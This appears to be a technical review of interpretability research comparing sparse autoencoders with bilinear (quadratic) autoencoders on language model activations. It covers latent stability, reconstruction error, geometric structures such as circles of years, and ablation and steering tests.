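Leask and colleagues give some reason to stop looking for a single true list of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members do not split into smaller parts. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second SAE had 2,304 such parts and, using about four per latent, explained 55% of the variance in the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions.

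The sparsity penalty encourages these mixtures. If a model stores three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with six latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can assign one to each combination, so it needs only one active latent. A composite bilinear latent at least makes its parts explicit, since C lists its atoms, but that doesn't show that the atoms are any more fundamental than the parts of "Einstein".

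The analogy with linear algebra is limited, though, because rotating the latents usually destroys the sparsity that makes them readable. If one latent responds to years and another to place names, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two latents that each respond to both. Dooms and colleagues themselves rely on one particular set of latents, since their viewer presents them one by one. Changing the sparsity penalty would replace many of the latents it shows.

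Song and colleagues argue that latents should be consistent across training runs. When latents change from run to run, other researchers cannot check a claim about a particular latent by training their own dictionary, and they have to repeat the work of labelling. Methods that steer a model or remove a concept from it also depend on the latent they act on not being an artifact of a single run. Explanations of larger mechanisms have the same problem if they are built from unstable latents. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unattainable on real data, but argue that stable parts make a useful decomposition more useful.

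They also show that latents with similar directions tend to have similar meanings. They had one language model write explanations for paired latents from two SAEs, and another rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. The most common latents had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. If bilinear latents follow the same pattern, the unstable ones will often represent rare concepts, which a researcher cannot easily recover by other means.

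Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for stability does not carry over directly to bilinear latents, because it relies on a theorem about exactly sparse codes and bilinear latents are almost never exactly zero. Under that theorem, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its members if every input uses at most k latents, the data are varied enough, and different sparse codes always give different outputs.

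One of their experiments shows that runs can disagree even when their latents closely match the true features. They generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but agreed with each other at only 0.77, because the extra latents let different runs represent the same feature in different ways. Low agreement between bilinear autoencoders could have a similar cause, but nobody has tested them on data with known quadratic features.

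*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, draws on both positions for SAEs. It recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating a set of features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. For composite latents, matching individual matrices may be too strict a test of stability, because two runs could recover the same plane but divide it between latents differently. One run might learn x₁² and x₂², for example, and the other their rotated versions. Song and colleagues list subspace alignment among the broader kinds of agreement that still need a definition. The overlap measure in the 2026 viewer could be a starting point if a researcher applied it to groups of latents from runs with different seeds.

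## Do quadratic latents reconstruct activations better than linear dictionaries?

Both papers report that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the table of products xxᵀ better than a standard SAE in most of the layers they tested. However, the SAE could use only a few dozen latents per token, while the bilinear autoencoders could use all of theirs. The papers also compare different kinds of quadratic latent, and those results are easier to interpret.

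### Atomic, composite and unrestricted latents

Dooms and colleagues trained all three kinds of latent on the even-numbered layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured the relative error in reconstructing xxᵀ. In each layer, unrestricted latents had the lowest error, followed by composite and then atomic latents. The paper plots these errors but gives no values in the text.

Dooms and colleagues conclude that combining atoms recovers structure that single products don't capture. They also see the order as systematic evidence that concept manifolds spread over far more directions than their dimension requires.

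But we would expect a similar ranking even if activations contained no manifolds. Composite latents are a special case of unrestricted ones, so the best unrestricted dictionary cannot have a higher reconstruction error than the best composite one. The unrestricted dictionary also has about five times as many trained weights (168 million compared with 34 million).

Overlap between latents is another possible cause. Because the decoder reuses the encoder's matrices, it double-counts any pattern that two latents share. For a given span, the error is lowest when the latents' matrices are mutually orthogonal and have length 1. An unrestricted C can mix overlapping atoms into orthogonal latents, which can lower the error just by removing the double counting. Atomic latents can't be mixed this way. Two squares (w·x)² and (v·x)² have orthogonal matrices only if w and v are perpendicular, so at most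 1,024 squares can be mutually orthogonal when d = 1,024.

A 2025 result from Dooms and Gauderis fits this explanation. Their mixed autoencoder had lower error than their basic one in all but the first layers, even though it had only 2,048 mixtures and the basic one had 16,384 latents. They read this as a sign that latents are better described as composites, and speculate that composite structure has not yet formed in the first layers. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training all three kinds of latent on normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Such data contain no manifolds, so any remaining gap would come from overlap and extra freedom.

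### Converting an SAE's error to product space

An SAE outputs a vector x̂, and a bilinear autoencoder outputs a table X̂. To compare them, both papers square the SAE's output and measure how far x̂x̂ᵀ is from xxᵀ. Let x have length 1, and write s = ‖x − x̂‖² for the SAE's ordinary error. The error in product space is then

S = ‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 1 − 2(x·x̂)² + ‖x̂‖⁴.

Expanding s gives s = 1 − 2x·x̂ + ‖x̂‖², so x·x̂ = ½(1 + ‖x̂‖² − s). Substituting this into the formula for S gives

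S = ½(1 − ‖x̂‖²)² + s(1 + ‖x̂‖²) − ½s².

If x̂ also has length 1, this becomes S = 2s − ½s², which is close to 2s when s is small. The error doubles because a small mistake e, perpendicular to x, appears in the table twice, as xeᵀ and exᵀ.

For example, let x = (1, 0) and x̂ = (0.96, 0.28), which also has length 1. The ordinary squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The matrix x̂x̂ᵀ has rows (0.9216, 0.2688) and (0.2688, 0.0784), while xxᵀ has a 1 in the top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. The squared differences between their entries add up to 0.1568, which equals 2 · 0.08 − ½ · 0.08².

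The doubling rule fails when x̂ has the right direction but the wrong length. If x̂ = 0.9x, then s = 0.01 but S = 0.0361, about 3.6 times as much. Dooms and Gauderis used the approximation and advised readers to double the SAE's error, while Dooms and colleagues used the exact formula.

### Results against the SAE

Both papers use a TopK SAE as the baseline, with K = 50 active latents per token in the 2025 paper and K = 32 in the 2026 paper. After the correction, both report lower errors for bilinear autoencoders "across most model layers and variants". Neither gives the size of the advantage in the text.

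The TopK SAEs may not have performed as well as they could. Dooms and Gauderis trained theirs with the same setup as the bilinear autoencoders, and Dooms and colleagues say they used the same hyperparameters for all their autoencoders. They don't report a separate search for settings that suit an SAE. Training was also very short for all the autoencoders, so the results may partly reflect how quickly each kind learns.

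Dooms and colleagues repeated the experiment on selected layers of two other open models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. They describe the Gemma results as consistent with those for Qwen. On Llama, both the bilinear autoencoders and the TopK SAE had much higher errors. The researchers expected this because they kept the number of latents fixed while the activations were twice as long, which makes the table of products four times as large.

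| Model | Entries in x | Distinct entries in xxᵀ | Entries per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1,024 | 524,800 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 664,128 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 2,098,176 | 256 |

The last column is based on 8,192 latents for every model, the number in the paper's setup. The caption of the Gemma chart gives 16,000. If the caption is right, the value for Gemma would be roughly half as large, and Gemma's errors would be hard to compare with Qwen's.

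The size of the table can't fully explain the error on Llama, because the TopK SAE also did much worse there and it never reconstructs the table. It used 32 active latents to reconstruct 2,048 entries instead of 1,024. The language model also seems to matter. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis found errors about 20% higher for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, whose activations have only 768 entries, than for Qwen3 in equivalent setups. They also found that stronger models of similar size generally gave lower errors. Retraining on Llama with four times as many latents would show how much of its error comes from the size of the dictionary.

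### Density and error

In the 2025 experiments, Dooms and Gauderis varied the weight α of the sparsity penalty on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average Hoyer density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the error. Raising it further increased the error. The mixed autoencoder had a better tradeoff between density and error than the basic one.

A density of 0.6 is about what chance would produce. If two projections l·x and r·x are independent and normally distributed, their product has a density of about 0.63 in a batch of 16,384 tokens (calculated for this report). Without a penalty, the latents were therefore on average hardly more selective than products of random directions. The penalty made them much more selective without raising the reconstruction error, so there must be many dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well, some far sparser than others. In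 some runs the penalty lowered the error, which Dooms and Gauderis take as a hint that the features are naturally sparse. It could also mean that the penalty helps short training runs converge.

A density of 0.2 is still far from the sparsity of a TopK SAE. A latent has this density if it takes the same nonzero value on about 4% of tokens and is zero on the rest. If all 16,384 latents behaved this way, an average token would have about 700 active latents, compared with 50 in the SAE. This conversion is rough because real latents have unequal values.

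### How low is an error of 0.14?

The only error either paper gives as a number is 0.14, which Dooms and Gauderis reached with a mixed autoencoder trained on 256 million tokens, apparently with 32,768 latents before mixing. By the formula above, an SAE would need an ordinary error of about 0.07 to match it. They don't report a TopK SAE trained for equally long, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

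To check that large dictionaries were not just reconstructing noise, Dooms and Gauderis calculated the best possible error on random inputs. Autoencoders with up to 65,536 latents had lower errors than this baseline. Even the best 32,768 latents would leave an error of about 0.94 on activations that point in completely random directions, far above the 0.14 error here.

But that baseline is easy to beat, because language model activations are not random directions. Suppose that 90% of every activation's squared length lay along one direction shared by all tokens. A single latent for that direction would then reconstruct the table with an error of 0.19, without distinguishing between tokens. Neither paper reports how large this shared component is in the Qwen models or how well a constant output would score. Subtracting the mean of xxᵀ before measuring the error would remove the problem.

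### Is the comparison fair?

A TopK SAE with K = 32 describes each token with 32 numbers and a list of the latents they belong to. With 8,192 latents to choose from, that list takes about 298 bits. A bilinear autoencoder of the same size describes the token with 8,192 numbers, eight times as many as the activation contains, and almost none of them are exactly zero. Most may be tiny, but thousands of small contributions could add up to a noticeable part of the reconstruction.

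One experiment comes close to a test with equal sparsity. Dooms and Gauderis applied TopK inside a bilinear encoder, keeping only the k largest products of the projections, and untied the decoder from the encoder. They needed k above 500 to match the reconstruction of their other bilinear autoencoders. They mention this in one sentence and do not give the error at k = 50, which would allow a direct comparison with their SAE.

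We would expect a bilinear autoencoder to need hundreds of latents if activations are mostly sums of linear features. 32 active linear features can produce up to 528 separate terms in xxᵀ, as explained in the section on what quadratic latents detect. An SAE gets all of these terms from 32 numbers because the correction squares its output, whereas a bilinear autoencoder has to reconstruct them with its own latents. The agreement between 528 and "above 500" may be a coincidence, since 50 features would give up to 1,275 terms.

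Another advantage of the bilinear autoencoder is that X̂ need not be the square of any vector. Suppose a dictionary's latents are the same for two equally likely activations a and b, which are perpendicular and have length 1. A bilinear decoder can output the average of their tables, ½aaᵀ + ½bbᵀ, which has an error of 0.5 in either case. An SAE has to output a single vector x̂, whose square has an average error of at least 0.75. The bilinear autoencoder therefore scores better, even though neither dictionary's latents identify which activation was present and the averaged table corresponds to no activation.

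We could remove this advantage by turning X̂ back into a vector, most naturally the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled by the square root of that eigenvalue. In the worked example from the section on training, x was (1, 2) and X̂ had rows (0, 2) and (2, 6), a relative error of 0.2 in product space. The eigenvalues of X̂ are about 6.6 and −0.6, and the recovered vector is roughly (0.74, 2.46). Its ordinary relative error is 0.055, lower than the error in product space, so this conversion may even help the bilinear autoencoder. Researchers could compute the eigenvector from L, R, C and the latents' values without building the whole table, although they would have to take the sign from the original activation. Neither paper reports trying this.

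### The latents still determine the activation

Even when the reconstruction error is high, 8,192 quadratic latents are usually enough to determine x, except for its overall sign. This follows from work on phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from only the sizes of its projections.

Squared projections onto almost any 2d − 1 directions determine a real d-dimensional vector up to sign, and fewer directions are never enough. Mixon (2014) states this result in *Phase Transitions in Phase Retrieval* and credits Balan, Casazza and Edidin with essentially proving it in 2006.

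To prove this, suppose x and y have the same squared projection onto each of 2d − 1 generic directions w. Then w·x equals either w·y or −w·y, so each w belongs to one of two groups: those perpendicular to x − y and those perpendicular to x + y. If y were neither x nor −x, both x − y and x + y would be nonzero, so neither group could span the whole space. But one group must contain at least d directions, which span the space because they are generic. Therefore y must be x or −x. With only 2d − 2 directions, we can put d − 1 in each group, so neither spans the space and vectors that differ by more than sign can have the same squared projections.

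So in two dimensions, three squares are enough. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same squared entries, 1 and 4. Adding the entries before squaring gives 9 for the first vector and 1 for the second, so a third projection, onto (1, 1), distinguishes them.

For d = 1,024, the threshold is 2,047 squares, about a quarter of the latents in the 2026 autoencoders. *Generalized phase retrieval* (Wang and Xu, 2016) shows that the latents don't have to be squares, since 2d − 1 generic quadratic forms whose matrices have prescribed ranks also suffice. The theorem makes it likely that trained latents determine x, but doesn't guarantee it, because these latents share atoms and aren't chosen at random.

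Even if x can be recovered in theory, it may not be recoverable reliably, because two very different vectors could have almost the same squares. Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues (2013) treat this stability as a separate question in *Saving phase*. They prove that random Gaussian directions are stable with high probability and suggest that directions concentrated on small parts of the space are not. *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging* (2014) reports that on the order of d log d squares are enough to determine a vector stably from noisy measurements. For d = 1,024, that is in the same range as 8,192, but the result doesn't specify the constant factor. It is unknown how stable trained latents are, and many of their values are so small that rounding could matter.

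The bottleneck that training creates therefore lies in the linear decoding, and the reconstruction error can overstate how much information is lost. The 1,024 entries of x determine the whole table xxᵀ, but a linear decoder cannot use this because it can only output weighted sums of fixed matrices. A nonlinear decoder could search for the one vector, up to sign, that agrees with all 8,192 values, and might recover x almost perfectly even when the linear reconstruction is poor.

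This works against the bilinear autoencoder in a comparison of sparsity, because untrained random latents would determine x just as well. A dictionary is useful because a person can understand a token from a few of its latents, and the theorem does not cover that case. If a researcher keeps only the 32 largest values, far too few squares remain to determine a general activation.

### Tests that would settle the comparison

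The most direct test would measure reconstruction error at matched sparsity. For each token, a researcher would keep the K quadratic latents that contribute most, set the others to zero, and plot the error against K beside the curve for TopK SAEs. Ideally, the autoencoder would also be trained with only K latents active, since one trained to use thousands of small values will reconstruct poorly when most of them are set to zero.

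Even at equal K, the two kinds of latent would differ in complexity. An SAE latent adds a multiple of one direction, while a composite latent has 16 atoms on average and can use up to 32 directions. Description length accounts for this by counting the bits needed to store the dictionary plus the bits needed to describe each token with it. Dooms and colleagues call minimum description length the natural measure of complexity and argue that it is well defined for polynomials, but neither paper reports it for any autoencoder. Unrestricted latents might lose their lead on this measure, because their 134 million mixing weights would add to their description length.

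Neither paper measures the language model's next-token prediction loss when a reconstruction replaces the original activation, either. This loss can differ greatly between two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, because a small component of an activation may strongly affect later layers. Either the eigenvector method or the constant coordinate described in the section on what quadratic latents detect would provide the replacement vector for this measurement.

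A brief search found no later work that ran any of these tests on a bilinear autoencoder. The closest work it found, *PolySAE* (2026), keeps the ordinary sparse encoder and reconstructs x itself, but adds quadratic and cubic combinations of the active latents to the decoder. Setting the coefficients of these terms to zero gives a standard SAE, so researchers can measure what the terms contribute while holding the number of active latents fixed. The result would not carry over to bilinear autoencoders, because PolySAE's quadratic functions act on the latents' values rather than on the activation.

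## What structures have been found in language models?

In both papers on bilinear autoencoders, plotted activations from small Qwen models form circles, triangles, clusters and curves. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained an autoencoder and then searched for groups of latents that might share a manifold, while Dooms and colleagues (2026) learned the groups during training. Neither paper tests whether the language model uses these shapes.

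### Two ways of grouping latents

The 2025 search uses the mixed autoencoder, whose matrix D compresses the latents into fewer mixtures. The entry of DᵀD in row i and column j is large when latents i and j contribute to the same mixtures. Dooms and Gauderis look for rows with several large entries of similar size. They raise each entry to the fourth power, which shrinks all but the largest, and compute the Hoyer density of the result. For example, a row with entries 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.69, while one with 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.005. Without the fourth power, the scores would be much closer, at 0.79 and 0.48.

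From a high-scoring row, they take the ten latents with the largest entries and combine them into one weighted sum, which is a quadratic form of rank at most 20. They then project the activations onto the three-dimensional space spanned by its three most important eigenvectors. Each point in the resulting plot is one token, and its colour shows how strongly the ten latents together respond to that token.

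Two latents can have a large entry in DᵀD without belonging to the same concept. There are eight times as many latents as mixtures, so latents have to share mixtures, and two that are rarely active together can do so with little interference. Dooms and Gauderis say the bottleneck picks up both correlations and anticorrelations. In one of their unfiltered plots, one side responds to words like "world" and "global" and the other to "believe", "think" and "feel". They suspect that the two sets of words share a subspace but have no deeper connection.

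The 2026 autoencoder does not require such a search, because its sparse matrix C assigns a small set of atoms to each latent. Each composite latent therefore has its own subspace, and the online viewer plots all 8,192 subspaces for layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

### How many dimensions do the latents use?

Dooms and colleagues measured how much of each latent its top one, three and five eigenvectors capture. On layer 18, five dimensions capture most composite latents well. Many need only one, and a minority use more than five. Most unrestricted latents have full rank, meaning they depend on all 1,024 dimensions.

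Dooms and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated geometries, and that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless training requires it. The second conclusion is easy to accept. Almost any mixture of 16,384 atoms has full rank, and the loss doesn't encourage lower rank, since the Hoyer penalty depends only on the latents' values.

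The low rank of the composite latents is harder to interpret as evidence about the language model. Each atom adds at most 2 to the rank, so five dimensions fully capture any latent with one or two atoms, whatever the data. Many latents could be this simple, because the limit on C applies to the whole matrix. The viewer lists the number of atoms for each latent, but the paper doesn't report how these numbers are distributed.

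If most latents do have around 16 atoms, those atoms must overlap or differ greatly in weight for five dimensions to be enough. Sixteen equally weighted atoms in unrelated directions would give 32 eigenvalues of about equal size, and the top five would capture only 16%. Training with 0.2% or 0.4% of the entries in C instead of 0.1% could separate the effect of the limit from that of the model. If the typical rank doubled each time, it would reflect the limit, but if it stayed the same, it would probably reflect the activations.

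In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun made a similar measurement on image models. They gave each feature 16 dimensions and found that it rarely used more than about four. That result doesn't carry over to language.

The rank of a latent can also exceed the dimension of its concept. If a concept lies along a single direction w, a bilinear autoencoder can keep the sign of w·x by learning the product (m·x)(w·x), where m is a direction shared by all activations. This latent has rank 2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½ if m and w are perpendicular unit vectors. Some of the apparent multi-dimensional structure may therefore come from representing ordinary linear features with products.

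### Four patterns in the viewer

Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns and name two latents for each.

In a **cone**, the active tokens spread from the origin along a line or a narrow cone. Latent 6885, which responds to specific years, is an example. Dooms and colleagues regard cones as the simplest geometry and note that one latent often contains several directions that are not perpendicular to each other.

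In a **cluster**, the tokens form separate groups. Latent 1972 responds to references to the United States, and its plot contains a small group for each token in "U.S.". Dooms and colleagues say that linear latents could cover the same points but would lose the grouping.

**Interpolation** means that one set of tokens lies between others. Latent 2753 places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The linear hypothesis also predicts this arrangement when an activation contains a little of each of several features. Intermediate positions also do not show that the model treats a concept as continuous. Gupta and colleagues found that activations could shift slightly from one weekday towards the next without the model treating them as intermediate times.

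A **subset** latent is positive on some uses of a word and negative on others. For example, latent 3021 separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. The model has not yet processed the next token, so the latent must reflect what the earlier text makes likely.

The sign of a latent doesn't always have such a clear meaning. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* had two judges compare the texts on which a latent was positive with those on which it was negative. The judges found coherent opposites in only 2 of 135 cases, no better than for random pairings, and unrelated texts in 64%. Those latents were linear, so their sign showed which side of the origin an activation was on, whereas the sign of a quadratic latent shows whether the directions with positive or negative eigenvalues dominate. Still, the result is a reason to check how many of the 8,192 latents behave like latent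 3021.

### Circles, triangles and years

In their 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis give two examples of what they call nonlinear manifolds. The first digits of years form a circle and different senses of "new" form a triangle, neither centred on the origin. Two other examples, subordinating conjunctions and negated verbs, look linear to them. In slides from May 2026, Dooms and colleagues add a triangle of words that express intensity, a curve of years, and a curve of holy people and places.

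A triangle can be a linear structure. Suppose three features have the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, and an activation contains them in amounts a, b and c that are never negative and add up to 1. The activation

x = aw₁ + bw₂ + cw₃

then always lies inside the triangle with corners w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a range of such mixtures fills it. An SAE with three latents could describe every point exactly. To show that the senses of "new" need more than this, a researcher would have to compare the quadratic description with three linear latents on the same tokens.

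Curves and circles are better evidence, because points along them have an order that a short list of directions doesn't capture. Years are the most convincing case, since Engels and colleagues and Modell and colleagues used different methods and also found years on circles or curves in GPT-2. But the three descriptions of years from bilinear autoencoders differ. The 2025 paper shows a circle, the slides show a curve, and the 2026 paper describes latent 6885 as several linear subspaces in superposition. These descriptions aren't necessarily contradictory, because the geometry of years depends on which latent a researcher looks at, and the plots may show different latents. The 2025 paper also used an older Qwen model.

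### How representative are the examples?

The authors hand-picked the examples above, but both papers also include plots that they chose by index.

| Sample | How the authors selected it | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 groups (2025) | filtered by score, then inspected | most concepts mainly linear; extra nonlinear structure in roughly half |
| Four latents (2025) | the first four | two unrelated concepts; a word pair; two linear directions |
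| Eight latents (2026) | hand-picked from the viewer | two for each named pattern |
| Six latents (2026) | the first few by index, without dense ones | two mainly linear; four closer to clusters |

The search favoured latents that interact with many others, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for all latents. Dooms and Gauderis also judged the plots by eye and gave no criterion for "nonlinear". Even with a random sample of 50 and a clear criterion, the true share could easily be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

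According to their captions, the small samples chosen by index contain no circles or curves. If these samples are typical, clusters and lines are common and smooth curved manifolds are rare. This finding is weaker than the 2026 abstract's claim that multi-dimensional geometries are "highly prevalent", and it comes from a single layer in each of two small models.

The 2026 sample leaves out latents 1 and 4 because they are dense, meaning they respond to a large share of tokens. Dooms and colleagues call these latents uninteresting and say about 10% of all latents are like them, which would be roughly 820. Dense latents may be hard to interpret, but they may still be important. When Dooms and Gauderis made an autoencoder order its latents by their contribution to the reconstruction, the dense ones came first.

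The viewer's text evidence is limited too. For each latent, it shows the six strongest contexts for each sign, with four tokens on either side. Claude labeled the 20 latents with the most spectral energy in two to four words each, but these labels have not been evaluated.

Such labels need a control, as research on SAEs shows. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) instead fixed parts of the SAE at random values and obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

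The same control would suit bilinear autoencoders. A transformer with random weights still gives different tokens different activations, so clusters for the tokens in "U.S." might well appear in that model too. A smooth curve of years in the right order would be much more surprising there. Neither paper reports plots from a random model.

### What does a visible shape prove?

Dooms and Gauderis argue that any structure visible in their plots must be present in the original activations, because the projection is linear. A linear projection can't bend a straight line into a curve, but the plots show only some of the tokens, and this selection can create a shape.

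Dooms and Gauderis plot only the quarter of their tokens on which a latent responds most strongly. If activations formed a round, structureless cloud in a plane and the latent's value were x₁² + x₂², this selection would remove every point within 1.67 standard deviations of the centre and leave a ring. They mention this problem for one of their random latents, where omitting weak activations may have produced an "illusory gap". The 2026 viewer includes some weak activations but samples strong ones far more often, which can have a similar effect.

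Selecting tokens by how strongly the latents respond doesn't easily explain the circle of years, though. A quadratic latent has the same value for x and −x, so this selection would leave a hole centred on the origin, but the circle is off-centre. Plotting every token that contains the first digit of a year, however weakly the latents respond, would show whether selection produces the circle.

Shapes can also arise from the choice of projection. Projection pursuit is the search for low-dimensional views in which data look interesting. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), every low-dimensional view of structureless normal data looks normal when there are far more points than dimensions, but some views do not when the two numbers are comparable. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result that, in high dimensions,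 normal data projected onto some directions resemble a shape chosen in advance.

Dooms and Gauderis had 256,000 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, or 250 per dimension, so pure noise is unlikely to produce shapes in the sample as a whole. It can produce them more easily for rare concepts. If only 500 tokens belong to a concept and their activations are linearly independent, some linear map to three dimensions can arrange them in any shape, including a circle. A bilinear autoencoder isn't trained to find striking shapes, but a researcher who picks the best of 50 plots is selecting for them to some extent. Researchers can check for this by keeping the subspace fixed and plotting tokens from new text. Dooms and colleagues don't say whether the viewer's tokens were separate from the training text.

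Synthetic data would provide another check, because the true shapes are known, but neither bilinear paper reports such a test. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes one for a different method, with 64 straight lines and 64 curved manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of four of these features, and the score measures how well the best-matching unit reconstructs each feature's contribution.

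### Testing whether the model uses the shapes

Even a shape that survives all these checks might have no effect on the model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that finding the right direction is only a correlational result until someone changes the activation and observes what happens. Both bilinear papers leave this test to future work, and Dooms and colleagues call ablation, the removal of a latent, the most fruitful next step.

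In an SAE, a researcher can ablate a latent by setting its value to zero and decoding. A bilinear autoencoder doesn't output an activation, so it is simpler to edit x directly. Let the columns of V be the eigenvectors of the latent's matrix with nonzero eigenvalues, and let x̄ be the average activation. The edited activation is

x′ = x − VVᵀ(x − x̄).

This replaces the part of x in the latent's subspace with its average and leaves the rest unchanged. The latent then has the same value on every token, so it no longer carries information. The researcher would run the remaining layers on x′ and compare the model's predictions with its original ones.

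Removing the subspace for latent 3021 should make the model worse at predicting whether a time or a place follows "in", while hardly changing its other predictions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures this as the ratio of the intended effect to the average side effect. A ratio near 1 means the edit affects other predictions about as much as the intended one. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension would serve as a control. Removing a single SAE direction would also be a useful comparison, because the extra dimensions would be unnecessary if it had the same effect.

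Steering, which means pushing an activation towards a different value of a concept, is more complicated with quadratic latents than with linear ones. Adding a positive multiple of w always raises a linear latent w·x, but a quadratic latent increases fastest along 2Wx, which depends on the activation x. For the form 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂, this direction is (6, 4) at the point (1, 0) and (−6, −4) at (−1, 0), so no single steering vector works for every activation.

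When activations lie on a curved manifold, the path along which they are moved also affects the model's predictions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model whose predictions followed a normal distribution, trying to shift the mean from 300 towards 700. Moving the activation in a straight line made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while moving it along the curve formed by the model's own activations preserved the distribution's shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports similar results on several reasoning tasks.

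A researcher could run the same experiment on the circle of years by averaging the activations for each digit, fitting a curve through the averages in the latent's subspace, and moving an activation along the curve while leaving the other dimensions unchanged. If the model uses the circle, its predictions should pass through the digits in order, and moving the activation straight across the middle of the circle should give less natural results.

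Keeping steered activations close to real ones requires data, so Dooms and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the weights could mathematically ensure that steering stays on the manifold. The weights determine the surface on which a latent's value is constant, but in a 1,024-dimensional space that surface generally has 1,023 dimensions, and real activations occupy only a small part of it. An edit can therefore keep the latent's value fixed and still produce an activation unlike any that the model produces itself.

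*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) steers an image generator with multi-dimensional features, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does the same with models that control robots. Brief searches found no comparable experiment with the latents of a bilinear autoencoder.

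## Can quadratic latents be composed with a transformer's own weights?

A bilinear autoencoder describes a language model's activation, but not how the model computed it. For example, if latent 3021 separates uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place, we would like to know which earlier features and which weights make it positive. In a model built only from linear maps and bilinear layers, we could work this out exactly from the weights, because quadratic forms combine with both kinds of layer by ordinary algebra. Real transformers also contain gates, softmax attention and normalization, and the algebraic expressions grow quickly even without them.

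### How a bilinear layer builds its outputs

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), which predates bilinear autoencoders, compares how ReLU layers and bilinear layers turn input features into output features. We can write the output of a ReLU layer as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) has a 1 for each unit the ReLU leaves unchanged and a 0 for each unit it switches off. But the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, so this formula doesn't simplify anything. In a bilinear layer, (Lx) ⊙ (Rx), m(x) is replaced by Lx, which is linear in the input. If x is a sum of features, every output is then a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and the weights determine how much each pair contributes.

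Sharkey was concerned that a network might represent exponentially many features, too many to list. He hoped researchers could instead learn how a layer builds features from a smaller set of simpler ones, much as a programmer understands a program by reading its code rather than listing everything it could do. He describes this part of the note as speculative.

Each output yₐ of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form xᵀBₐx. Stacking the matrices Bₐ gives a table with three indices, called a third-order tensor. To study a particular output direction u, we add up the matrices with the entries of u as weights:

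Q = u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + … , so that u·y = xᵀQx.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) analysed layers by splitting Q into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, as researchers do with the matrix of a bilinear autoencoder's latent. But here Q comes from the network's own weights, so the weighted sum of squares equals u·y exactly, with no reconstruction error.

### Tests on image classifiers

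Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network had one bilinear layer, 300 units wide, between linear input and output layers. Each digit has its own output direction and therefore its own Q, and the eigenvectors of Q can be displayed as images. Many of the strongest looked like a whole digit or one of its strokes. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. When they retrained the network from different random starting weights, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit matched closely across runs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

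In a later, longer paper, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that eigenvectors can reveal overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on certain outlying pixels. Training on noisy images produced eigenvectors that looked more like digits.

They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one. It had a single large positive eigenvalue, and projecting an image onto the corresponding eigenvector measured its similarity to the target. The task suits the method unusually well, since a squared projection is large both for a pattern and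 for its opposite. Because the network had to learn a threshold, it also benefited greatly from biases, which have the same effect as appending a constant to the input. This is some evidence that the constant coordinate missing from bilinear autoencoders can matter in practice.

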